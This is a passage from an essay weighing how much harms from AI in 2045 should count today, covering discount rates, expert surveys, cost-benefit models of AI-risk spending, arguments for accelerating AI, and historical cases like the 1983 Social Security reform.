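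Beard and Kaczmarek offer a newer defence, based on the fact that causes work only forwards in time. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, with a one-way passage from the first to the second. Rescuers in either shaft can help miners in the second, but only rescuers already in the first can help the miners there. If every rescuer treated all the miners alike, those in the first shaft would get less help overall, so rescuers there should favour the miners near them. People alive today are like the miners in the first shaft, because nobody from the future can come back to help them.

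This is a reasonable argument for leaving later people the problems they will be able to handle, but not a problem that would kill them before they could handle it. Beard and Kaczmarek accept this and conclude that pure time preference greatly weakens the duty to make a good future slightly better, while barely affecting the duty to ensure that there is one. They leave open what follows if later people could help themselves but predictably will not.

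### What the experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues identified 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals and asked them which discount rate an international organization should use for public projects whose effects last more than a hundred years. In 2014, 185 of them answered with numbers. The answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Those rates would give a harm of 100 in 2045 a weight of between 57 and 83.

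The experts agreed on r but disagreed a good deal about δ. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5 percent, the average 1.1 percent and the highest 8 percent. Most experts did not apply the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values for δ, η and g into the formula, the median result was 3 percent, one percentage point above the median recommendation. Many of the experts had reasons for recommending a lower rate that the formula leaves out. For example, those who commented on uncertainty recommended lower rates than the rest.

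In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later put the same questions to philosophers. The average recommended rate was 2.27 percent, the same as the economists'. The philosophers' median for pure time preference was much lower, at 0.075 percent, but their median for η was higher (1.25 against 1), and the two differences roughly cancelled out. This result is fragile because few philosophers were willing to give a number. Of the 46 that Nesje and colleagues found with relevant publications, 29 replied and 11 recommended a rate. University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91 percent of the philosophers were comfortable with 2 percent, which amounts to ten people.

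For deaths, the relevant answers are those about δ alone. A loss of 100 in 2045 counts as 91 at the economists' median rate and 99 at the philosophers'. Even the economist who chose 8 percent would count it as 23. These figures are rough, because both surveys asked about money over more than a century, and respondents thinking of a particular child might have answered differently. The experts' disagreements matter enormously for the year 2200, but a loss in 2045 keeps substantial weight on any of their answers.

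### If the next generation is richer

Somebody who sets δ at zero can still object to making sacrifices for the people of 2045 because they will probably be richer. Consumption per person in Western countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for two centuries. If it grows by 1.6 percent a year, the economists' median forecast, the average person will be 35 percent richer by 2045. With η at 1, an extra dollar would then do 74 percent as much good as it does now.

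AI could make this objection much stronger. If it did most human work, growth might be far faster than any on record. At 10 percent a year, the average person in 2045 would be six times as rich as today, and with η at 1.5, an extra dollar would do them about as much good as 7 cents does the average person now. Asking a shop assistant in 2026 to pay higher taxes for their benefit would be like taxing the poor to support the rich, and it would be odd to justify the tax by citing the technology that was about to make the beneficiaries rich.

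Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that Rawls saw a difficulty in asking early generations to save for later ones who would be better off as a result. Rawls thought the early generations' sense of unfairness was natural but misplaced, because saving nothing would be disastrous. He therefore asked poor generations to save less than rich ones, and allowed net saving to stop once a society had firmly established just institutions. On this view, people today may have no duty to make the next generation richer than themselves.

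Anyone who relies on the objection should be willing to apply it to the present too. Stern and Chris Taylor, replying to Nordhaus, who had discussed values of η as high as 3, considered a transfer from a rich person to someone with a fifth of the resources. With η at 3, the transfer would do good even if more than 99 percent of the money were lost on the way. People who say the future is too rich to need help, but oppose much smaller transfers to the poor today, are probably motivated by something other than concern for equality.

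A larger problem with the objection is that it concerns extra income for people who are already richer, while Vardi and others fear a different kind of harm. An extinct generation has no income to enjoy, and economic growth before a catastrophe does not compensate the people who die in it. If people will pay a fixed share of their income to avoid a given risk of death, the amount they will pay grows at the rate g. When η is 1, the Ramsey rule discounts that amount at δ + g, so the two growth terms cancel and only δ remains. A death in 2045 therefore counts for nearly as much as a death today, even if people are much richer by then.

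Job losses raise a different problem, because g is an average. Parfit called the argument from richer successors a good one, but he insisted that it gives a reason to discount benefits to people who are better off, and some of our successors may not be. If a worker's income in 2045 is 30 percent lower than it would be today, then with η at 1, an extra dollar is worth 1.43 times as much to that worker as it would be now. Even after a discount of 0.5 percent a year for pure time preference, a benefit of $100 in 2045 counts as $130, so the Ramsey rule gives a negative discount rate for this person.

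Average income can rise even if there are many such people. Suppose a third of the population loses 30 percent of its income and everyone else gains about 67 percent. The average still rises by 35 percent, as in the economists' forecast. But a dollar given to each person would then be worth 87 cents of today's money on average, rather than 74, because it does much more good for those who lost income. This distribution is invented, and whether AI will push wages up or down is a separate question, but the example shows that a growth forecast alone can't settle how much a worker's loss should count.

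A defender of the objection could reply that a richer society can afford to compensate the losers. That is true, and future compensation is cheaper to fund than the same payment today. At 2 percent interest, a government that set aside 69 dollars now would have 100 dollars to pay out in 2045. Parfit considered this argument in the case of a policy that might cause genetic deformities. If the government will in fact compensate the victims, it has some reason to be less concerned about later cases, since money invested now will have longer to grow, but the low cost of compensation is irrelevant if it won't pay. The reply therefore works only if somebody arranges the compensation. People should start discussing that beforehand, and early discussion was most of what Vardi asked for.

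It also matters whether the people of 2045 would be missing out on a gift or suffering a wrong. One of the philosophers in the survey by Nesje and colleagues gave η a value of zero for wrongful harm to future generations and 1.5 for everything else. On that view, a wrongful loss counts just as much when the victim is rich. Rawls's position has a similar consequence, because even after net saving stops, each generation must maintain just institutions and the material base they need. Mass unemployment and political resentment, which Vardi feared, could damage those institutions even in a country that was growing richer.

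### Partiality towards one's own children

Some defenders of pure time preference appeal to special duties. Parents may, and probably should, care more about their own children than about strangers, somewhat less about their grandchildren, and less still about each later generation. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". It resembles pure time preference but depends on distance in the family tree rather than in years.

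Partiality toward nearer generations gives some reason to neglect the year 2500, but it counts against neglecting 2045, because the next generation are the people it favors. Mogensen describes this partiality as an addition to the concern that people owe to everyone. The addition shrinks with each generation, possibly to nothing, but on this view a descendant never counts for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate would eventually put descendants below that level. At 1.5 percent a year, one person alive today would outweigh 1,710 descendants living in 500 years. Mogensen thinks that nobody should accept this unless they would also put one relative before 1,710 strangers living now. Parfit likewise thought that such a discount should level off, since it is hard to see why the fifth generation should concern anyone more than the sixth.

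Arrow suggested another kind of partiality, in which each generation may give its own welfare extra weight and treat all later generations more or less alike. This would reduce what adults today owe to people in 2045, but it fits poorly with what most people think about parents. Common-sense morality allows parents to spend money on themselves that they could have saved for their children, but hardly allows them to ignore a serious danger to a child's life.

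Another limitation is that kinship covers only one's own family. A childless person in Texas has no family tie to most of the children in Brazil. Mogensen tries to address this by asking what people owe collectively. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third person are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two people, but only by working together. Neither has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the third person, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. Mogensen argues that, in the same way, everyone now alive may together have a special reason to care for the next generation, who are collectively their children. He leaves open who exactly belongs to this "world community" and whether it can act as a group. The argument is probably easier to accept for a single country, which has a government that can act for its citizens.

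Rawls relied on ties of this sort too. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society, including the generation they belonged to. He assumed that all the people choosing were contemporaries and had no interest in one another's welfare. They would then have had no reason to save for later generations, because nothing they saved could benefit them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he therefore supposed that they were like heads of families, who care about their immediate descendants. He later replaced this assumption with a test of fairness, under which the right savings principle is the one that any generation would want earlier generations to have followed. Vardi's appeal fits both versions, since heads of families would want to know about a danger to their children, and few people today would have wanted their parents' generation to ignore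 a foreseeable catastrophe because it was 19 years off.

*The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) observes that justice as reciprocity seems not to apply between generations that never overlap, since people in the distant future can do nothing in return. This difficulty does not arise with the next generation, because today's children will overlap with today's adults for decades. They will staff the hospitals and pay the taxes that support today's adults in old age, so a duty to them can rest on fairness as well as affection.

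### Choices that decide who is born

Parfit also discovered a puzzle that seems at first to undermine duties to future people. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Large policies change where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy.

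Suppose a reckless policy makes life in the year 2200 much worse than it could have been, though still worth living. The people of 2200 cannot say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. This makes it hard to identify anyone the policy harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Few conclude that the reckless policy is acceptable, and Mogensen calls it absurd to think that the welfare of future people does not matter when our actions change who will exist. But the problem makes it harder to base duties to the distant future on the wrongness of harming particular people.

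The non-identity problem does not apply to children already alive. A girl who is five in 2026 already exists, whatever governments and AI companies decide this year, and she will be 24 in 2045 if she lives. If a decision causes her to lose her livelihood or her life, she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. The problem can arise only for people conceived after a decision takes effect, and only in relation to that decision. Somebody born in 2035 has a straightforward complaint against a reckless choice made in 2040. Since roughly three-quarters of the people expected to be alive in 2045 have already been born, the problem applies to at most about a quarter of them.

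Some people hold the stricter view that only people alive now matter. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, the discount rate would then have to follow the rate at which present people die. That rate was about 0.8 percent a year in 2021. At that rate, a harm of 100 in 2045 still counts as 86.

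## How much present people should pay to reduce the risk

Someone who thinks only living people matter can still ask how much they would pay to avoid being killed by AI. Governments have a standard way of pricing small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and United States agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million.

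### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied that figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. He used the comparison to show that people make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, without arguing that 4 percent was the right amount.

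In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and efforts to reduce a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a fixed period. Consumption gives enjoyment now, and mitigation improves the chance of having a later life to enjoy. The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good on either side, which gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

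Here *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and since Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, 10 million dollars comes to about 180 years' worth. Jones first put in figures he thought were low:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He then built a fuller version, in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Its baseline assumptions are:

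- Without mitigation, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction, and spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.
- The danger comes after ten years, and people discount welfare at 1 percent a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The 15.8 percent figure is far above 1.8 percent mainly because spending is much more effective in the fuller model. At the optimum, 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.275 percent, compared with 0.01 percent in the first calculation.

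| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also found cases where the best spending is zero, typically when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. For example, it is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent and everything else stays at the baseline. Since nobody knows the true values, he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in about two-thirds, which is more than 310 billion dollars a year according to Gilson (2026),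 writing for Stanford's business school. When Jones counted one future generation as large as the present population, the average rose to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs where the best spending was zero fell to 15 percent.

### A mismatch in the units

These percentages are too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' worth of GDP. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending would remove only two-thirds of that risk. The benefit is therefore worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP, roughly a quarter of the cost.

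The cause seems to be that the model measures the two sides of the choice in different units. It measures spending in decades of GDP, so a full year's GDP enters as one-tenth, but it measures the value of a life in years of consumption. Using decades for both divides the value of life by ten, which has the same effect in the equation as dividing the risk by ten. The corrected answers are therefore among the results Jones already gives. For a risk of 1 percent, the corrected answer is to spend nothing, which is his answer for 0.1 percent. For a risk of 5 percent, it is to spend 8.3 percent of GDP, which is his answer for 0.5 percent.

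The correction strongly affects whether future generations are needed to justify the spending. After it, at a 1 percent risk (Vardi's ceiling for extinction by 2050), the first dollar returns only about 42 cents to people alive today. Spending is worthwhile for them only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. If one future generation also counts, the best spending at a 1 percent risk rises from zero to about 5 percent of GDP a year. The average of 8.1 percent from the random runs must also be too high, since it comes from the same equation.

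Jones's first calculation holds up better, though the 1.8 percent is then a one-time share of a single year's GDP, which for the United States is still about 560 billion dollars. He told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and this may well be true even though the model overstates the gap. The fuller model assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth billion. If there are cheap, useful projects that nobody has funded, a modest budget could be worthwhile even where the corrected model puts the best amount to spend at zero.

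### The same risk in 2045

Jones put the danger ten years away in his baseline. His figures can also be used to calculate what avoiding the same danger in 2045 would be worth, though he did not do this himself. The mismatch does not affect this calculation, which covers only the value of the benefit.

Suppose, as Jones does, that a 40-year-old has 40 years left, worth 180 years of consumption. Assume also that each remaining year has equal value, so that each is worth 4.5 years of consumption. In ten years this person will have 30 years left to lose. With a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, and a discount factor of 0.99 a year, removing that half is worth

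0.005 × 30 × 4.5 × 0.99^10 = 0.61

of a year's consumption today. In 2045, which is 19 years away, the same person will have 21 years left:

0.005 × 21 × 4.5 × 0.99^19 = 0.39

The answer falls by about a third, to some $22,000. Most of the fall comes from the person's age. Discounting over the extra nine years takes off less than 9 percent, and the rest is due to the 40-year-old having fewer years left to lose. For a child the loss of nine years matters much less:

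| Age now | Years of life left now | Danger in 10 years | Danger in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Each figure is the most a person should be willing to pay in total, in years of average consumption, if the payment were certain to remove half the risk. The figures are rough because people do not all die at 80, and a 59-year-old may value the next year more than a 20-year-old does. A ten-year-old has no money, so a parent or a government would have to pay.

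Distance therefore reduces what an adult should pay out of pure self-interest, and for someone who is 60 now it removes nearly all of that amount. But the child still has a larger stake in a danger that arrives in 2045 than the 40-year-old has in one only ten years off. A population contains people of all ages, so its total stake falls much less with distance than the stake of its older members.

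### What a government could justify

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion by a route that does not depend on Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider three dangers together and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years from Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

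1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.17

A constant risk that adds up to 17 percent over a century is about 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe of this kind would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

AI contributes about 1 of the 1.85 percentage points. Assuming a constant risk suits nuclear war better than AI, because the danger from AI probably depends on when particular machines arrive. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the years of greatest risk from AI may be more than a decade away.

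They then propose a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the government's range, and discount at 7 percent a year as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade. The benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With the estimates they consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

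If the benefit came only in 2045, the cautious figure would drop to 351 billion dollars, and the measures would no longer pay for themselves. This is largely due to the 7 percent discount rate. At 3 percent, the figure would still be about 724 billion. Their best estimate of the effect, 0.5 percentage points, would justify the cost at either rate.

Most of the money in this package would go to biological defenses, such as vaccines and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, while AI safety and governance would get at most 10 billion dollars. The package as a whole is therefore weak evidence about AI. But on the same cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans now alive would justify spending 10 billion dollars on AI if it had only about a 1-in-52,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic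 AI risk at under 100 million dollars a year when they wrote.

Shulman and Thornley still see a use for longtermism. They argue that voters would never accept a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They also argue that such a policy would add little safety, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures. Longtermism can instead add money for things that do little for people now alive, especially refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. If Americans came to care enough about this to pay $5 a year each, the government would have $1.65 billion a year to spend on it.

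### Guesses about risk and effectiveness

All these sums depend on the probability of catastrophe and how far money would reduce it, and nobody has measured either. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones's paper as bold but questioned both numbers. He noted that Covid had a clear connection to individual deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggested climate change as another comparison, because its probabilities are more predictable and its harms more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing them.

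Jones supports his figure for the risk partly with Grace's survey of AI researchers, whose median answers for extinction or a similarly bad outcome were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari listed reasons to distrust such answers, including the effects of wording and people's tendency to give moderate percentages for very unlikely events. He also quoted critics who object that people worried about existential risk designed and funded the survey. Changing the wording of the survey's questions about dates shifted the answers by decades, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between 1 percent and 5 percent. With the units corrected, however, that difference changes the optimal spending in Jones's model from nothing to 8 percent of GDP.

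The effectiveness figures are even less certain. Jones's baseline implies that 400 billion dollars would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points from the same sum, over 20 times as much, though their figure covers three dangers rather than one. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

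Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari pointed out that some people dislike unknown probabilities and prefer to plan for the worst plausible one, which would probably lead them to spend more. He also noted that some catastrophes, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of political power, do not involve death. The value of a statistical life does not measure these harms, so the calculations leave out most of what worries Vardi.

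### Other uses for the money

Even a program that passes a cost-benefit test may not be the best use of the money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the most effective ones save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000. If Shulman and Thornley's package lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 per death. With their higher estimate of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive would do better to buy mosquito nets, and could be far more certain that they worked.

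This is a strong argument about where the next donation should go. It is a weaker argument against the package, because the charities would run out of ways to save lives at that price long before they had spent 400 billion dollars. AI safety spending also has diminishing returns, so the first billion might save lives much more cheaply than the average. And governments seldom choose between these two things. The United States already pays millions of dollars per life saved through transport and environmental rules, and either use of the money would be cheap by that standard.

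### The case for going faster

Some people who care mainly about the living draw the opposite conclusion, that AI should come sooner. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says that acceleration is justified largely by its benefits to billions of people alive today, who would get new medicines sooner and become much richer. On this view, delay also harms people, because some would die waiting for a cure.

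Jones (2023) had already examined this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagining an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carry a one-time risk of killing everybody. The risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which is η in the Ramsey rule. If η is close to 1, a society should accept a 35 percent chance of extinction. If η is 2, the limit is 4.9 percent, and if η is 3, it is 1.9 percent. When η is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do for anybody, so even infinite wealth would raise the last two limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent.

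Longer lives change the answer far more than wealth does. If AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits for η of 2 and 3 would rise to 29.0 and 26.5 percent. Most of this comes from how Jones discounts the future. He adds the death rate to a yearly discount rate of 1 percent, so the total falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent and the future becomes worth a third more. People would then break even at a 25 percent risk, because a 75 percent chance of a future worth a third more has the same value as the original future with certainty.

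Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk in this model. With very little discounting and no medical gains, the acceptable risk for η of 2 falls to about 3 percent, because there is so much to lose. With the medical gains, it rises above 90 percent, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean faster population growth forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

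In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case aging. He estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and that they could expect about 1,400 if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, meaning the risk is below about 97 percent.

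That result depends almost entirely on the size of the medical benefit. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom also recognizes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and that the choice is usually when to launch, not whether to. In his more detailed models, people wait while researchers make the technology safer, though rarely for more than a few years. He favors moving quickly until the machines exist, then being ready to pause briefly before using them fully, since safety work can achieve most during that pause.

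Anyone who argues for building transformative AI quickly because it would benefit people alive today cannot also argue that it is too far off to worry about. It can cure a living person's cancer, for example, only if it arrives within that person's lifetime, and its dangers could then arrive within that lifetime too.

### Where parents and children differ

Bostrom points out that old people have more reason to hurry than young people do, and his simplest timing formula shows how much their preferred launch dates could differ. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Under the formula, a person with 15 years left to live should want to launch immediately, a person with 40 years left should want to wait about eight months, and a child with 70 years left should want to wait more than five years, until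 the risk is down to 11 percent.

The person with 15 years left has about a 30 percent chance of dying of something else during the child's preferred wait, so waiting that long is bad for them. The formula probably understates the disagreement. It assumes that each person's chance of dying stays the same from year to year, but ten-year-olds hardly ever die, and they lose little by waiting a decade or two as long as the cures arrive before they are old. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so the calculation leaves out members of the next generation who haven't been born yet.

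He considers the reply that grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake. But grandchildren also love their grandparents and might accept a faster launch for them, so he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. This seems doubtful, because many parents would give up some of their remaining years to spare a child a one-in-ten chance of dying young, and few would want the child to run that risk for them.

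People may also reject the gamble for themselves. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is 58, and under the formula with these numbers, someone his age should favor launching at once. But he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, though he may think the risk is much higher than 20 percent.

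## Whether it is too early to act: the argument and three historical cases

Andrew Ng compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars and said he wasn't working on it because he did not know how to do so productively. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied in 2019 that a distant risk may still require action now. The latest safe time to start is the date of the danger minus the lead time, which is the time between starting work and having a solution in use. If dangerous AI will arrive in 2045, work can wait until 2040 if a solution takes five years, but should have begun in 2020 if it takes 25.

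Russell imagines astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years after he was writing. Governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not say in advance how much time they needed. An unknown lead time is therefore a reason to start sooner, so Ng's uncertainty about how to solve the problem is partly a reason to reject his position.

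The asteroid example favors Russell, though, because astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead and engineers know roughly what they would have to do, which is push the asteroid off course. Ng could accept everything Russell says about asteroids and still insist that in 2015 nobody knew what the equivalent would be for AI.

Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false, because it relies on the feeling that nobody is about to send billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He said a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe on arrival. He also named work that could begin immediately. AI systems are usually designed to pursue a fixed objective that people have specified, and he wanted researchers to replace that design because people cannot completely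 specify what they want.

Events have given some support to Russell on this point, since there was evidently productive work to do. In 2017, two years after Ng's interview, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a machine on people's judgements of which of two behaviors they prefer, so nobody has to write down the objective. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. But the method also made AI far more useful, which probably sped up its development, and it hasn't solved the problem Russell described.

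Another argument for waiting is that people will deal with the dangers as they appear. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies will take care of AI's serious risks. Russell objected that such a culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and preventing them, so it cannot be a reason for them to keep quiet. He added that learning from disasters can harm even the industry concerned. In the two decades after 1990, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident.

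### The value of waiting

Russell's argument shows that distance alone does not make early work pointless, but it doesn't show that early work is better than later work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord made a serious case that early work is often much worse, even though he regards existential risk as one of the most important problems there is. He said that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that a different kind mattered, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

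He had reason to say so. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, so a safety rule written in 2014 would have had to fit machines that nobody had yet invented. An outdated law is also worse than an outdated research paper, because companies still have to obey it.

A little arithmetic shows what the case for waiting depends on. Let *a* be the chance that acting now solves the problem, *w* the higher chance that better-informed people could solve it later, and *q* the chance that the danger arrives before they get to it. Waiting is better than acting now if

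*w*(1 − *q*) > *a*

If *a* is 30 percent and *w* is 60 percent, waiting is better as long as the chance that the danger arrives first is below 50 percent. With Ord's factor of ten, that threshold rises to 90 percent.

But the formula assumes that people get only one attempt. Suppose they try now and, if that fails and the danger has not yet come, try again later. With a 20 percent chance that the danger arrives first, waiting gives a 48 percent chance of success. Trying twice gives

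0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.64

if the early failure does not spoil the later attempt. So the value of waiting is a strong reason against early action mainly when the early action uses up something that people will need later, such as money or public trust, or when it commits them to a course they cannot leave. It is a weak reason against cheap measures that they can revise.

### Work that gains from an early start

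Ord did not conclude in 2014 that people should wait. He thought the right question was which work to do first, and he listed four kinds that gain from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction. A correction does more good the earlier it comes.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill or influence. A university degree is worth more at 20 than at 60, because there are more years in which to use it.
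- Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord guessed that an hour spent early on bringing people into a field could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. If safety research needs many successive discoveries, its lead time could be much longer, and hiring more researchers at the end would not shorten it much.

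He advised spending the following decade mainly on general preparation and leaving most of the specific research for the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research needed to find out whether a risk is real, or to persuade other academics to take the subject seriously. The advice also depended on when roughly human-level AI would arrive. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left about 25 to 35 years.

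The decade he wrote about has ended, and he now expects transformative AI sooner. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent range runs from 3 years to 100 years. This range implies how likely a project of a given length is to finish in time:

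| Time the project needs | Chance of finishing before transformative AI |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% |
| 5 years | about 80% |
| 12 years | about 50% |
| 100 years | 10% |

Ord applies the five-year figure to his own work. He once thought it was too late to write another book about existential risk, because a book takes about five years to have much influence. But a one-in-five chance of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value, and a person's best available project is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

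He therefore wants slow work to continue, such as founding research fields, training students and rising through a government department. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and he did not know what the term meant. Governments now compete for the field's several hundred practitioners. Anyone who dismissed it in 2016 because they thought AI was decades away would have misjudged both when AI would arrive and how long it takes to train several hundred experts.

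Ord also wants quick measures, because AI might come while the world is least prepared for it. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't agree until the events are upon them, when only the crudest responses will remain. He thinks governments prepare too little for an early date, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may focus on one too much and neglect projects that need five years or more.

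The two essays are compatible. In 2014 the danger seemed far enough away for specific research to wait. By Ord's own estimates it may now be close, so the reasoning that favored postponing that research in 2014 now favors doing much of it. Only someone who expects transformative AI much later than Ord does can still use the value of waiting as a general reason to put off work on AI risk.

### Social Security in 1983

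Governments have sometimes acted a generation ahead, with very different results. In early 1983, the fund that pays old-age pensions in the United States was months away from being unable to pay them on time. Congress passed a rescue in March, and Ronald Reagan signed it on April 20. Much of the law dealt with the emergency, for example by delaying a cost-of-living increase for six months, but one provision was meant for the following century, when the large generation born after the Second World War would retire.

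The 1983 Social Security law raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 very slowly. The age stayed at 65 for people born before 1938, then rose by two months for each birth year until it reached 66 for those born in 1943. It stayed there for people born through 1954, then rose in the same steps to 67 for those born in 1960 or later. The first people to face a later retirement had 20 years of notice. The oldest people with a full pension age of 67 were 23 when Reagan signed the law, and they will turn 67 in January 2027, nearly 44 years later.

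The forecast behind this provision was unusually easy. Everyone who would retire by 2027 was already an adult, so the government's actuaries could count them and apply death rates. Their financial forecast was less accurate: they first expected the reserves to last until about 2060, but by 2025 they expected them to run out in 2034. A large part of the error came from rising inequality, which moved a growing share of earnings above the cap on Social Security tax. The higher retirement age still reduced the shortfall.

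Raising the retirement age also cut benefits. Someone who retired at 62 received 80 percent of a full pension under the old rules and receives 70 percent under the new ones. Older voters kept their pensions intact while people too young to vote lost part of theirs, and the loss is hardest on those who are physically unable to keep working until 67. But workers had decades to adjust their savings, and Congress could have repealed the increase at any time in the 20 years before it began.

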